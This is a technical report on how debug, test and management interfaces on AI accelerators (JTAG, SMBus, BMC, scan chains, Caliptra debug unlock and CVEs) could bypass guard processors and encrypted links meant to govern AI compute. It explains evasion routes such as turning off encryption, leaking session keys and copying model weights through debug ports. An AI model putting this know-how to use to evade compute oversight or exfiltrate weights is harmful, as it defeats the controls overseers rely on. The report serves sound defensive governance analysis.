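# Debug, test and management interfaces that bypass encrypted AI accelerator data links

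## Guard processors, encrypted links and the accelerator's other connections

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a module built around one or more chips, that does the large volume of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. One example is NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). It keeps model weights and working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory beside the processor in the same package. Data enters and leaves through two kinds of link. PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose connection between a server's main processor and its other devices, including the network cards through which accelerators reach other servers. NVLink is NVIDIA's faster connection between accelerators.

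Besides its data links, an accelerator has many connections that engineers use to test the chip at the factory, find faults, load and repair firmware (the low-level software built into a device), and read temperatures once the module is in a rack. This report calls them sideband interfaces. They matter to one family of proposals for governing AI, in which a small auditable processor sits on an accelerator's data links to monitor or limit what the accelerator does. If a test port reaches the same memory or settings as the data links, the processor can miss what happens through that port even if it works perfectly on the links.

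### The interlock design

Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the fullest account of such a device in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. A flexHEG consists of a guard processor, which they call a Guarantee Processor, and a secure enclosure. The guard processor monitors the accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules, such as a cap on the computation in a training run. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier that protects the hardware by revealing tampering or responding to it.

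Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guard processor. For robust guarantees, they favour placing it directly on the main data path, an arrangement they call an interlock. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already includes an "accelerator interlock" through which executable instructions must pass. In the 2025 version, the interlock is "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator", so it can monitor or stop the flow.

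The approach depends mostly on the premise that the data links are the only way into the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne count it as a benefit that the guard processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, because nobody has to trust its internals, chip designers can disclose less, and engineers can adapt the guard to new accelerators faster. But the premise is itself a claim about the internals. Verifying it requires knowing what every other pin does, and treating the accelerator as a black box leaves that unknown.

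The interlock could be a block on the accelerator's own die, a small companion chip beside it, a part of the HBM, or a separate component that works like a network relay. The closer it is to the processor, the more traffic it has to handle. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 TB/s between processor and HBM, 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe (the NVLink and PCIe figures count both directions). They estimate that encryption at roughly 75 operations per byte would take the equivalent of 3% of an H100's computing power for all NVLink traffic, 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for HBM. Encryption is only part of the overhead. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) calls the performance loss from passing all of a chip's traffic through a guard processor an open engineering question.

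For existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing or reprogramming the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. This is easier to build, but NVLink traffic between accelerators in one rack does not go through that card. The premise that the guarded link is the only path for data would therefore have to hold for a whole tray or rack, including every management connector on it.

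The guard processor also controls the encryption keys. The procedure that Petrie and Aarne propose for forming a cluster starts from a declared map of which devices may exchange data. Each guard processor reads from the map which devices it must send to, and gets their public keys from a local table or from an outside governance system, which can also limit bandwidth and time. It generates a random session key, loads the key into the encryption engine on its outgoing path, and sends each approved recipient a copy that only that recipient can decrypt. The recipients load the key into the engines on their incoming paths. An accelerator without the key cannot read the traffic, so whoever controls the keys controls membership of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromises one node can read or forge the traffic of every node whose key that node holds. This is because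 each sender uses one key for all its recipients, since AI workloads often send the same data to many places.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on all the information-carrying wires between a data centre and the outside world. It too assumes that no traffic goes around the taps, in this case because the site is physically monitored. It leaves the detection of hidden communication devices to others, and relies on rules rather than the taps to limit how much unverifiable information, such as GPU temperatures and fan speeds, may leave the site. Those readings are ordinary management data, and inside a server they travel over sideband interfaces.

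### What link encryption protects

Petrie and Aarne choose AES-GCM, a cipher that current products already use on PCIe. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how protected environments on the CPU and the GPU negotiate a shared key and encrypt what crosses the untrusted PCIe link between them; in a flexHEG the guard processor would supply the key. Nertney (2023), in the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains how the cipher works. It encrypts each message using the key and a 96-bit number that changes every time, so identical messages look different on the wire. Each message carries a tag that depends on the key and the ciphertext; the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if anyone has altered it. Both ends also count messages, so the receiver rejects a recorded message if someone sends it again. An attacker with access to the wire can still cut it, or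 measure how much traffic flows and when, but cannot read the content or change it unnoticed. This protection ends at the encryption engine, so a connection that reaches the chip behind the engine bypasses it. Because the data there is unencrypted, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for separate tamper protection of the compute cores and the accelerator's memory.

### The connections of a real module

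The Open Compute Project, an industry body through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, publishes OAM, a standard for accelerator modules. It specifies their size, connectors and pins so that modules from different makers fit the same baseboard, the circuit board beneath them. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* describes Gaudi accelerators as supporting the standard, so the pin list applies to real products. NVIDIA's H100 server modules use NVIDIA's own connector, so the list is only an indirect guide to their connections.

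The table draws on the Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, a March 2023 draft, and on the earlier final version, *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5*. It leaves out power, clock, reset and similar pins.

| Connection | Purpose | Version 1.5 | Draft of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First JTAG port (5 pins) | Serial port for testing and debugging the accelerator chip | Required | Required |
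| Second JTAG port (5 pins) | The same kind of port at a higher voltage | Optional | Optional |
| SMBus | Monitoring, commands and firmware updates from the server's management controller | Required | Required, I3C-compatible |
| I2C, with the module in control | Access to other components on the baseboard | Optional | Optional, I3C-compatible |
| UART | Serial text console | Optional | Optional |
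| Debug-presence pin | Signals a debugger on the baseboard | Required | Listed without a status |
| At-scale debug pin | Cuts off the baseboard's JTAG path when high | Optional | Listed without a status |
| Manufacturing-mode pin | Puts the module into manufacturing mode when low | Optional | Listed without a status |
| Firmware-recovery pin | Starts the module in recovery mode when low | Optional | Listed without a status |
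| Test-mode pin | Puts the chip into an electrical compliance mode when low | Optional | Listed without a status |
| Fifteen test pins | None given | Optional | Optional |
| Two management links | Vendor-specific traffic between modules | Optional | Optional |

Little changed between the versions apart from the move to I3C, a faster successor to I2C. The standard requires both JTAG and SMBus, so a designer who wants a guard processor on an OAM module has to deal with both. The public documents don't give the function of the fifteen test pins, and only the maker can say where they lead. The management links are high-speed pairs that run from module to module, in a ring when the host link is PCIe. They are separate from the host links and the ordinary links between accelerators, so a guard processor that covered only those two would miss them. Five other pins indicate how the module's neighbours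 connect, and the draft reserves the setting with all five low for test use by the vendor.

All these pins share two connectors with the data links and run down to the baseboard. Plug-in cards are similar. NVIDIA's manual for the BlueField BF1600, which is a controller card and not an accelerator, shows SMBus and JTAG pins on the PCIe edge connector next to the data lanes. The PCIe card format reserves those positions, so a guard processor inserted between an accelerator card and its slot would probably have to handle those pins too.

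An attacker does not always have to be near the server. SMBus connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that operators use to manage the server remotely, and Petrie and Aarne describe a separate management network for the BMC in NVIDIA's current racks. Power pins can also be used in an attack, although they are not designed to carry data. Petrie and Aarne note that briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment can make an unprotected device accept firmware with an invalid signature.

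### The three questions

A sideband interface is a danger to a guard processor only if someone can do something useful through it without crossing an encrypted link. They might load code, so that the accelerator runs a workload the guard processor has never checked. They might read out weights, results or keys unencrypted. They might also disable protections, for example by turning off link encryption or reopening a debug port that the maker had locked.

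On small embedded devices, the answer to all three questions can be yes. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, describes how a debugger on an unrestricted port can halt the processor and reach memory. It also describes how attackers can use such a port to change settings or bypass secure boot, the start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature. This evidence is about chips other than AI accelerators.

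There is less public evidence about AI accelerators than about other chips, and it is of a different kind. In both versions of the OAM standard, the Open Compute Project lists register dumps, memory dumps and debug access as the purposes of the JTAG port. This shows that designers of AI accelerators want the port to read out data, but not which memory a given product exposes or whether the port still works after the module ships. Many answers for accelerators therefore have to be inferred from other chips or from standards like this one. Such inferences can be wrong in either direction, because a large accelerator may have better locks than a microcontroller but also has far more places where designers could forget one.

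### The tenant's adversary and the guard's adversary

Most of the relevant protection in today's accelerators serves confidential computing, which defends against a different opponent. A tenant rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and wants to keep data and code secret from the server's operator. According to Nertney, the H100's confidential mode encrypts the GPU's link traffic and blocks outside access, including through JTAG. Its threat model covers software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks" such as a probe on the PCIe bus, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Three years later, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reported that commercial threat models still left out physical attacks. It also reported that memory isolation on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected environment in the server's CPU, outside the accelerator's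 control.

A guard processor has to constrain the accelerator's owner, who holds the hardware, runs the host software, employs the technicians and can take a module to a laboratory.

Turning the protection off has different consequences for confidential computing and for a guard processor. On the H100, the operator can turn off confidential mode with a command over PCIe or through the BMC. The tenant can tolerate this because the GPU wipes its memory before it passes to another user, and because the tenant can demand attestation, a signed report of the device's identity, firmware and configuration, and refuse to send any data if the report is wrong. But an owner who wants to run a forbidden workload already has the data and the code, and is willing to run them with confidential mode off. A protection that the operator can switch off, as long as the tenant can find out, can therefore be sound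 for confidential computing and nearly worthless for a guard processor, unless the guard withholds something the accelerator needs to work.

The Open Compute Project's OAM standard has the same gap. Version 1.5 and the later draft both require intrusive debugging to be disabled for remote access, and allow it to be re-enabled only through physical access or with a cryptographically authorised token. This is a sensible rule against a remote intruder, but it doesn't stop the server's owner, who has physical access.

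How hard an owner will try depends on the agreement. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that evades domestic rules to act covertly, with a few trusted employees, because of the risk of whistleblowers. A state that cheats on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and one that breaks it openly could assign thousands. They also point out that the number of devices an attacker must defeat depends on the goal. Stealing a set of weights may require defeating only one, while getting around a usage limit may require defeating thousands or millions. A sideband attack that needs hours of bench work per module could therefore be adequate for theft but useless for a secret training run, while one that works by remote command through the BMC would serve for both. Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than to be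 absolutely tamper-proof.

### How long a slow interface needs

Sideband interfaces are slow, but given enough time they could move a large amount of data. The minimum time to move *N* bytes over a serial bus is *t* = *cN*/*f*, where *c* is the number of clock cycles per byte and *f* is the clock frequency. JTAG moves one bit per cycle, so *c* is 8. I2C, SMBus and I3C add a ninth bit to each byte, and a UART usually adds two bits. At 400 kHz, a common speed for I2C, moving the full 80 GB of an H100's HBM would take at least 9 × 80 billion ÷ 400,000 = 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days.

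The table compares that with a 32-byte key, the size that 256-bit AES-GCM uses. The UART and SMBus speeds come from the OAM standard. The I3C speed is the standard maximum clock rate for its basic mode, 12.5 MHz, and the JTAG speed assumes a fast connection at 50 MHz.

| Interface | Speed | 80 GB of HBM | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| UART | 115,200 bits/s | 80 days | 2.8 milliseconds |
| I2C | 400 kHz | 21 days | 0.72 milliseconds |
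| SMBus | 1 MHz | 8 days | 0.29 milliseconds |
| I3C | 12.5 MHz | 16 hours | 23 microseconds |
| JTAG | 50 MHz | 3.6 hours | 5 microseconds |
| PCIe, one direction | 64 GB/s | 1.25 seconds | negligible |

These speeds are upper limits, because commands, addresses and waiting also take time. A bus may also have no route to memory, in which case its clock rate doesn't matter. Whether a route exists depends on the interface and the product.

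Where there is a route, JTAG is too slow to link accelerators into a hidden training cluster, but fast enough to copy a finished model. At 50 MHz, it carries about 6 MB per second, some ten thousand times less than PCIe. However, a thief needs to copy the model only once and can use many ports at the same time. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would need the memory of nine H100s at one byte per parameter. Copying it through nine JTAG ports in parallel would take no more than the 3.6 hours needed for one H100.

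The right-hand column is more troubling. A setting that turns off link encryption or reopens a debug port may be a single bit, and a session key is 32 bytes. Even I2C at 400 kHz can carry either in under a millisecond, and the bulk data can then travel over PCIe and NVLink at full speed. Petrie and Aarne propose a cluster procedure in which each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so a single leaked key would let an attacker decrypt everything that sender transmits until the key changes. A slow interface therefore matters most as a way to turn off a protection. Limiting the speed of a management bus would delay the copying of weights by days, but it would not prevent someone from using the bus to turn off a protection.

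## JTAG and debug ports

JTAG offers the most direct route into a chip of all the sideband interfaces. Engineers use it to read memory and control processors, and the OAM standard requires it on every module. JTAG is named after the Joint Test Action Group, which formed in 1985 to find a better way to test assembled circuit boards. The engineering body IEEE adopted the group's method as Standard 1149.1 in 1990. Chip makers have since used the same few pins for many other purposes, so someone who finds a JTAG port knows how to send commands to the chip but not what those commands can do.

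### Wires, states and registers

JTAG needs four wires. TCK carries a clock signal, TDI carries data into the chip and TDO carries data out, each at one bit per clock cycle. TMS, short for "test mode select", controls the port. An optional fifth wire, TRST, resets the test logic.

The wires lead to a circuit called the test access port, or TAP. Its controller has 16 states, and at each clock cycle the level on TMS determines which state comes next. In the reset state, the test logic does not affect the chip's normal operation. A second state is for waiting. The other 14 form two similar loops of seven, one for the port's instruction register and one for its data registers. According to Embecosm, a firm that writes software development tools, each loop takes a register through capture, shift and update. The chip copies a value into the register, moves that value out through TDO bit by bit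 while a new one enters through TDI, and then puts the new value into effect.

The instruction register determines which data register the tester accesses. According to *Target Interface JTAG* by SEGGER, a maker of debug probes, every port must have two data registers, and any others are optional. The boundary-scan register covers the chip's pins. The bypass register is a single bit, so when several chips share one chain of wires, data for one chip can pass quickly through the others.

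Reading a chip's identity code shows how the parts work together. The table assumes the chip has the optional 32-bit identification register, which the port selects automatically after a reset.

| Clock cycles | TMS | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The controller reaches the reset state, wherever it started |
| 6 | 0 | It moves to the waiting state |
| 7–8 | 1, 0 | It enters the data loop and reaches the capture state |
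| 9 | 0 | The chip copies its identity code into the register, and shifting begins |
| 10–41 | 0 (31 times), then 1 | The 32 bits come out on TDO, lowest bit first |
| 42–43 | 1, 0 | The controller passes through the update state and returns to waiting |

The 43 cycles take less than a microsecond at 50 MHz. One debug port that Arm licenses to many chip makers returns the identity code 4BA00477 in hexadecimal. The lowest bit of an identity code is always 1, which distinguishes it from the 0 that a bypass register returns. The next 11 bits (23B) are Arm's manufacturer number, the following 16 (BA00) identify the part, and the top four give the version, 4.

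For any other operation, the tester first goes through the instruction loop to select a different data register. Microchip's *29.4 TAP Controller* describes a chip with four-bit instructions, which allow at most 16 of them. Large chips often have longer instruction registers, and makers may keep some instructions private. Makers can describe each chip's port in a language included in the IEEE standard, but the description may list a private instruction only as a code to avoid. An auditor with the public description therefore has an incomplete list of what the port can do.

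### Pins, processors and internal instruments

Boundary scan, the original use of JTAG, places a one-bit cell between each ordinary pin and the logic behind it. The cells form a shift register that lets a tester record the level on each pin or set the outputs, and so find broken solder joints without probes on the board. Boundary scan does not reach memory or processor registers, and on an encrypted link it could capture only ciphertext. However, anyone who can set a chip's output pins can control the parts connected to them. Engineers use this to write to flash memory through the pins of a neighbouring processor. If an accelerator's firmware chip has similar wiring, an attacker could use boundary scan to replace the stored firmware, and only secure boot would stop the accelerator from running the replacement.

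In processor debug, the tester shifts an address and a command into a data register, a debug unit inside the chip performs the read or write on the internal bus, and the tester shifts out the result. Other commands halt a processor core, change its registers, step through its program and let it resume. A debugger can thus load code into memory and direct the core to run it. In many designs, the debug unit can also access memory without halting any core.

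Judging from other chips, the most useful targets in an accelerator would probably be the small control processors that run firmware and configure memory and links, rather than the thousands of arithmetic units. If one of these processors gave access to HBM, the debug protocol would slow reads only a little. Arm's JTAG debug port moves each 32-bit word in a 35-bit exchange, and the controller needs about five more cycles to pass through its states. At 50 MHz, reading 80 GB would take about 4.4 hours, compared with 3.6 hours if every clock cycle carried a bit of data.

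Another standard, IEEE 1687 or "internal JTAG", covers access to instruments built into a chip, such as temperature sensors, clock controls and memory self-tests. A large chip may have hundreds, so the standard arranges them on a path of variable length. A tester sets one-bit switches in the path to open or close branches, and the instruments on a closed branch are left out of the path. Some instruments only report a measurement, while others can change a clock or overwrite memory. Scan chains are often reachable through the same port. Someone who watches only the pins can't count the closed branches, so an audit would need the maker's description of the whole network and a way to check that it is complete.

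### A debug connector on a real card

NVIDIA's *PCI Express Pins Description* lists a ten-pin debug connector on the BlueField controller card. The connector follows CoreSight, Arm's debugging architecture. Four pins carry the JTAG signals TCK, TMS, TDI and TDO. Three are grounds, one gives the probe a reference voltage, one resets the whole target, and the last position is empty so that the plug fits only one way round.

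The card therefore offers JTAG on both the debug connector and the PCIe edge connector, so blocking the edge pins would leave the debug connector exposed. A pin list can't show whether both sets of pins lead to the same TAP, or whether a card sold to customers still accepts debug commands. NVIDIA also notes that a card can hold TMS high to keep the TAP controller inactive. This works because five cycles with TMS at 1 always lead to reset, as the table above shows. But holding TMS high only sets its default state, and a connected probe can pull the wire low.

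### JTAG over a network

A debug probe normally sits beside the board. A BMC can do the same job if the board's designer connects it to the JTAG pins. An engineer can then run the debugger remotely, sending register reads and writes over the management network. Software on the BMC turns them into signals on the four JTAG wires and sends back the output bits. Network delay makes stepping through a program slow, but it matters less for copying memory, because the BMC can carry out a long batch of operations by itself.

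The Open Compute Project's draft of version 2.0 of the OAM standard lists a primary JTAG port among the sideband interfaces through which a BMC communicates with the module. Nertney writes that the BMC has its own memory and network interface, and that technicians who log into it can get full access to the server. If the BMC is connected to the JTAG port, someone could use the port without visiting the machine. The standard doesn't show which servers make this connection or leave it working.

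The standard prohibits remote use of intrusive debug functions, though physical access or an authorised token can lift the restriction. The draft counts a function as intrusive if it reads or writes memory or general-purpose registers, or alters program flow. It gives JTAG and UART as examples.

That definition covers most of the threats a guard processor should address. But the rule does not stop an owner at the rack, and it does not specify how the module distinguishes local access from remote access. A BMC and a probe on a cable can produce identical signals on the JTAG wires. The at-scale debug pin in the OAM pin list can cut the baseboard's JTAG path, but if the baseboard drives that pin, an owner who controls the baseboard also controls the pin.

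### Ways of locking the port

Makers can close a debug port for good, or leave a way to reopen it for repairs and fault analysis.

| Lock | What reopens the port | Consequence of a leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disablement | Nothing, by design | No secret to leak | The maker loses a way to diagnose returned chips |
| Password | A secret that matches a stored value | Opens every chip that shares the password | Each person who debugs a chip learns the secret |
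| Signed challenge and response | A signature on a fresh random number | A used response is worthless; a leaked signing key opens every chip that trusts it | Someone has to run and guard a signing service |

Permanently disabling the debug port suits a guard processor best, because it leaves no procedure for re-enabling the port that an owner could abuse. It usually depends on a fuse, so it is only as reliable as the circuit that reads the fuse. Without the port, the maker also has more trouble finding out why an accelerator failed, which matters commercially because accelerators are expensive.

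A password is a simple way to lock a debug port, and a well-designed chip stores only a hash of it, so that reading the stored value doesn't reveal the password. But anyone who learns the password can reuse it. A maker can limit the damage by giving each chip its own password.

In a signed challenge-response scheme, the chip generates a random number, and the person at the port has to return it signed with a private key kept elsewhere. The chip itself stores no unlocking secret. Because the number changes each time, the signer can decide on each unlock separately and count them. If each accelerator needs its own signature, unlocking ten thousand of them requires ten thousand approvals. This matters for rules that an owner could evade only by unlocking many devices.

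Delegation can remove that advantage. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock*, which covers the company's microcontrollers, describes an access certificate that one company gives another. The recipient can create as many unlock tokens as it needs without going back to the issuer. This is convenient for product support, but a regulator who issued such a certificate would not know how many unlocks had occurred. Silicon Labs also offers an unlock that preserves the contents of flash memory and RAM, which helps engineers analyse a failure. On an accelerator, an equivalent unlock would leave weights and keys available to whoever opened the port.

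### Debug unlock in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the block in a chip that starts first and verifies the firmware that follows. It is intended for data-centre CPUs, GPUs and other large processors (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*). CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-hardware group, named Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners when it announced version 2.1. Their participation makes Caliptra a good guide to how future accelerators may lock their debug ports, but it does not establish that any particular accelerator contains the design.

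Caliptra uses a password and signatures at different stages of a chip's life. During manufacturing, a tester submits a 256-bit token. The start-up code hashes the token with SHA-512 and compares the result with a value in the fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) justifies using the simpler password method on the grounds that the chip is still in an authorised company's facility. That argument fails if a guard processor's designers distrust the factory.

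For chips in production, the procedure is stricter:

1. During manufacturing, the maker burns up to eight hashes into the fuses, one for each debug level. Each hash covers a pair of public keys.
2. Whoever wants access sets a "debug intent" pin before Caliptra leaves reset. The hardware then erases two secrets, before any debug interface opens. One is the unique device secret, from which the chip derives its identity keys. The other is the field entropy, a set of extra random values that the owner can add after delivery.
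3. The debugger requests a level. Caliptra answers with its 32-byte device identifier and a 48-byte random challenge.
4. The holder of the private keys signs the challenge with two algorithms, one based on elliptic curves and one, ML-DSA, that should also resist quantum computers. The debugger sends back a 7,500-byte token with both signatures, both public keys, the identifier, the level and the challenge.
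5. Caliptra hashes the public keys, compares the result with the fuse value for that level, and verifies the signatures. If everything matches, it signals the approved level to the rest of the chip.

Software alone can't start an unlock, because Caliptra requires both a hardware signal on the debug-intent pin and a signature, whereas the OAM rule accepts either physical access or a token. An accelerator's owner can set the pin, so the signature is the main protection against them.

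The signer is the integrator (the company that builds Caliptra into its chip) or whoever holds the keys on its behalf. A data-centre company that buys accelerators from a chip maker would need the maker's cooperation to unlock them. But a company that designs accelerators for its own data centres could sign its own unlocks, unless an outside party controlled one of the keys.

The access available also depends on the integrator. The lowest level gives JTAG access to Caliptra's processor and to a companion controller that manages the rest of the chip. The integrator assigns the other levels, and can use them to open the JTAG port for the whole chip or to switch on test functions. One accelerator could therefore expose much more than another with the same version of Caliptra. Even a locked production chip keeps one JTAG function, which is access to the controller that records the chip's life-cycle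 state, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. A response from the port therefore doesn't prove that debugging is open.

The erasure protects Caliptra's own secrets. CHIPS Alliance also requires a signal for the rest of the chip to clear its secrets, but the accelerator's designer must choose which ones. If the designer omits the session keys in a link-encryption engine or the weights in HBM, they may survive. The risk is greater because Caliptra's ordinary firmware can run the signature check long after start-up, if someone set the pin before the reset ended. An owner could in principle start the accelerator with the pin set, load a model, and then complete the unlock. The accelerator would have lost its identity secrets by then, so a guard processor that required attestation before releasing any session key should reject it. Both the attack and the defence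 are inferences from the published design.

Erasure also seems to be temporary. CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification describes it as irreversible, but the organization's provisioning guide reserves clearing the fuses for decommissioned chips. The debug procedure probably destroys only the working copies. If so, the chip would recover its identity at the next normal start, and a later attestation might not show that someone had opened it for debugging.

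### A flaw in Caliptra's debug lock

In August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed a flaw in this procedure. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the code did not adequately check which device a token was for. Someone with access to the integrator's signing service could use a token for one chip to unlock another with the same debug key hash in its fuses. The random challenge still prevented the reuse of old tokens, and chips with other keys were safe. The flaw affects start-up code versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1, along with some firmware releases. The project rated its severity at 1.8 out of 10.

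The rating is reasonable for ordinary use, since the attacker already needs a trusted position. The flaw would do more harm in a governance scheme where inspectors relied on the signing service's log to learn which accelerators had been open to debugging, because the log could list a harmless test unit while a different machine was open. The flaw may also be hard to fix. Start-up code of this kind is normally built into the silicon, so chips with an affected version would keep that part of the flaw for life. The disclosure concerns Caliptra's design and does not identify an AI accelerator that shipped with it.

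Attackers can also target the check physically. The supply-voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe against firmware signatures should apply equally to debug tokens, because the chip accepts or rejects both through the same kind of yes-or-no test.

### NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell systems

Nertney describes three modes for the H100. The confidential mode turns off JTAG. The developer mode keeps the same protections except on the data paths that profiling tools need, which suggests that JTAG stays off there too. In the third mode, confidential features are off, and the GPU operates normally without any of the confidential mode's firewalls.

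It is less clear whether JTAG is blocked in normal operation. Nertney presents blocking it as a feature of confidential mode, which suggests that the mode adds the restriction. But NVIDIA may lock the port on every GPU it ships, by fuses or other means. The designer of a guard processor would have to ask NVIDIA or require confidential mode at all times. The 2023 paper is about the H100, so its statement may not apply to Blackwell or later chips.

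On 4 September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two vulnerabilities in its HGX baseboards, which carry several GPUs, and DGX, its complete servers. Both affect Hopper systems up to and including version 1.7.1 and Blackwell systems up to and including version 1.2.0. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration of the VBIOS, the firmware that a GPU loads when it starts, which an attacker could use to "set an unsafe debug access level". GCVE (2025), another vulnerability catalogue, describes the same problem in the LS10, an NVLink switch chip, under CVE-2025-23302.

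NVIDIA rated each flaw 4.2 out of 10 (medium severity) and listed denial of service as the possible impact. An attack would be complex and would require local access and at least low privileges. NVIDIA scored the effect on confidentiality as none and the effects on integrity and availability as low. At the time of disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of exploitation. The disclosures therefore don't document anyone reading weights or loading code through a debug port. They also don't mention JTAG, so the debug access level could govern some other route.

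NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) places the switch-chip flaw in the class "Internal Asset Exposed to Unsafe Debug Access Level or State", and CIRCL gives the same class number for the VBIOS flaw. Hopper and Blackwell systems evidently have more than one debug level, and a configuration mistake can leave the wrong one available. Closing debug access then depends on each firmware release being correct, and on the owner installing the release that fixes a mistake. The severity scores are for an attacker who wants to harm the owner. An owner trying to escape a guard processor would gain nothing from denial of service, but might use the debug level.

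GCVE (2026) reports a related flaw in NVIDIA's later B300 systems. It is in a microcontroller called the CX8 MCU and could let an attacker change unsupported settings, possibly causing denial of service and data tampering. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) gives it a severity of 5.9. NVIDIA classified it as a weakness in which internal or debug modes let someone override hardware locks. That is close to what a guard processor's designer fears, but the published description doesn't link the flaw to JTAG, confidential mode or link encryption.

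### Answers to the three questions

Someone with an open processor-debug port can load code. CHIPS Alliance plans for this in the manufacturing of Caliptra, allowing a tester to load firmware into the companion controller's memory over JTAG while the chip is in an unlocked state. A finished AI accelerator may allow the same, but this is an inference, and it depends on which processors the port reaches and whether the maker's lock holds.

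JTAG can also read out data, and the evidence for this on accelerators is stronger because the OAM standard lists register and memory dumps as purposes of the port. Confidential mode blocks this readout on the H100. For any given accelerator, the maker would have to confirm whether an open port would expose HBM or only the small memories of its control processors.

A debugger that can write to control registers could probably disable protections by switching off link encryption or changing what the firmware enforces. No NVIDIA disclosure described here shows anyone doing so on an AI accelerator. The two 2025 vulnerabilities show a narrower failure, in which the restriction on debug access could itself be changed. Until a maker shows otherwise, the designer of a guard processor should assume that an unlocked JTAG port allows all three.

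## Scan chains, manufacturing test modes and memory test ports

A debugger works through a chip's processors and internal buses, so it can reach only what they can reach. Scan chains give a tester access to almost every storage bit in the chip's logic, including bits that no software can address. Engineers often operate scan chains through the JTAG port, but also through dedicated pins and, on NVIDIA's GPUs, the PCIe link. The HBM stacks beside the processor have their own test ports, and the memory maker can use one of them without involving the processor.

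### Why chips contain test circuits

A speck of dust or a badly formed wire can leave a connection anywhere on a new chip stuck at 0 or 1, and many such faults show up only in rare states. For example, to check the carry into the top bit of a 64-bit counter that adds 1 every clock cycle, a tester who could only let the counter run would have to wait 2⁶³ cycles, or about 2,900 years at 100 MHz.

A scan chain lets a tester set a 64-bit counter to any value without waiting for it to count that far. To build one, designers add a shift mode to the flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. A flip-flop normally stores the output of the logic in front of it, but in shift mode it copies the neighbouring flip-flop. The tester can then shift any value into the counter in 64 cycles, one bit per cycle.

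The table follows one test of an eight-bit version of the counter.

| Clock cycles | Mode | What happens | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Shift | The tester feeds in the number 15, one bit per cycle | 00001111 |
| 9 | Capture | The counter's logic adds 1, and the flip-flops store the result | 00010000 |
| 10–17 | Shift | The result comes out bit by bit while the next pattern goes in | Next pattern |

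If the carry from the fourth bit to the fifth is stuck at 0, the tester reads 00000000 instead of 00010000, which shows roughly where the fault is. The tester unloads each result while loading the next pattern, so *n* patterns take 9*n* + 8 cycles, or 908 cycles for 100 patterns.

The chain also shifts out values that the tester did not load. If someone lets the counter run normally and then switches it to shift mode, the current count comes out. On a processor, the same switch would shift out the data being processed at that moment.

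Scan is usually one function of a wider test mode. A chip in test mode may also take its clock from the tester, connect memory arrays to test pins, or override circuits that normally restrict access, because the factory has to test the restricted parts too. Makers generally use fuses to disable these modes before sale.

### Scan at the scale of an accelerator

A single chain of 10 million bits would take 10 million cycles to load, so designers divide the flip-flops among many chains that shift at the same time. With 1,000 chains of 10,000 bits each, loading takes 10,000 cycles, or 0.1 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The chains hold 1.25 MB in total. Even a JTAG port transferring one bit at a time at 50 MHz could carry that in 0.2 seconds.

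On an accelerator, those bits would include configuration settings, each control processor's position in its program, intermediate results of calculations and, unless the designer has excluded them, keys in the link-encryption engine. They would not include a whole model, because caches and HBM are dense memory arrays rather than flip-flops, and scan can reach an array only indirectly. The tester loads an address into the flip-flops in front of the array, runs the clock, and captures the word that comes out. At 32 bytes per scan load, this reads about 320 kB per second, so reading a 50 MB cache would take around 2.6 minutes.

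HBM is harder to read through scan chains. *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), a standard from the memory-chip industry body JEDEC, requires the memory to be refreshed every 32 milliseconds to renew the charge in its cells. Scan takes over the logic that sends the refresh commands, so the data would start to decay unless the tester arranged refreshes between reads.

### What test compression hides

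Connecting both ends of 1,000 chains directly would take 2,000 pins, which few chips can spare, so test compression reduces the number needed. A circuit at the input expands a few bits from the tester into values for all the chains, and a circuit at the output combines many chains into a few pins. The output circuit usually relies on XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If four chains hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, the tester receives a single 1, and seven other combinations would give the same result. Some designs compress the whole output of a test into one short signature.

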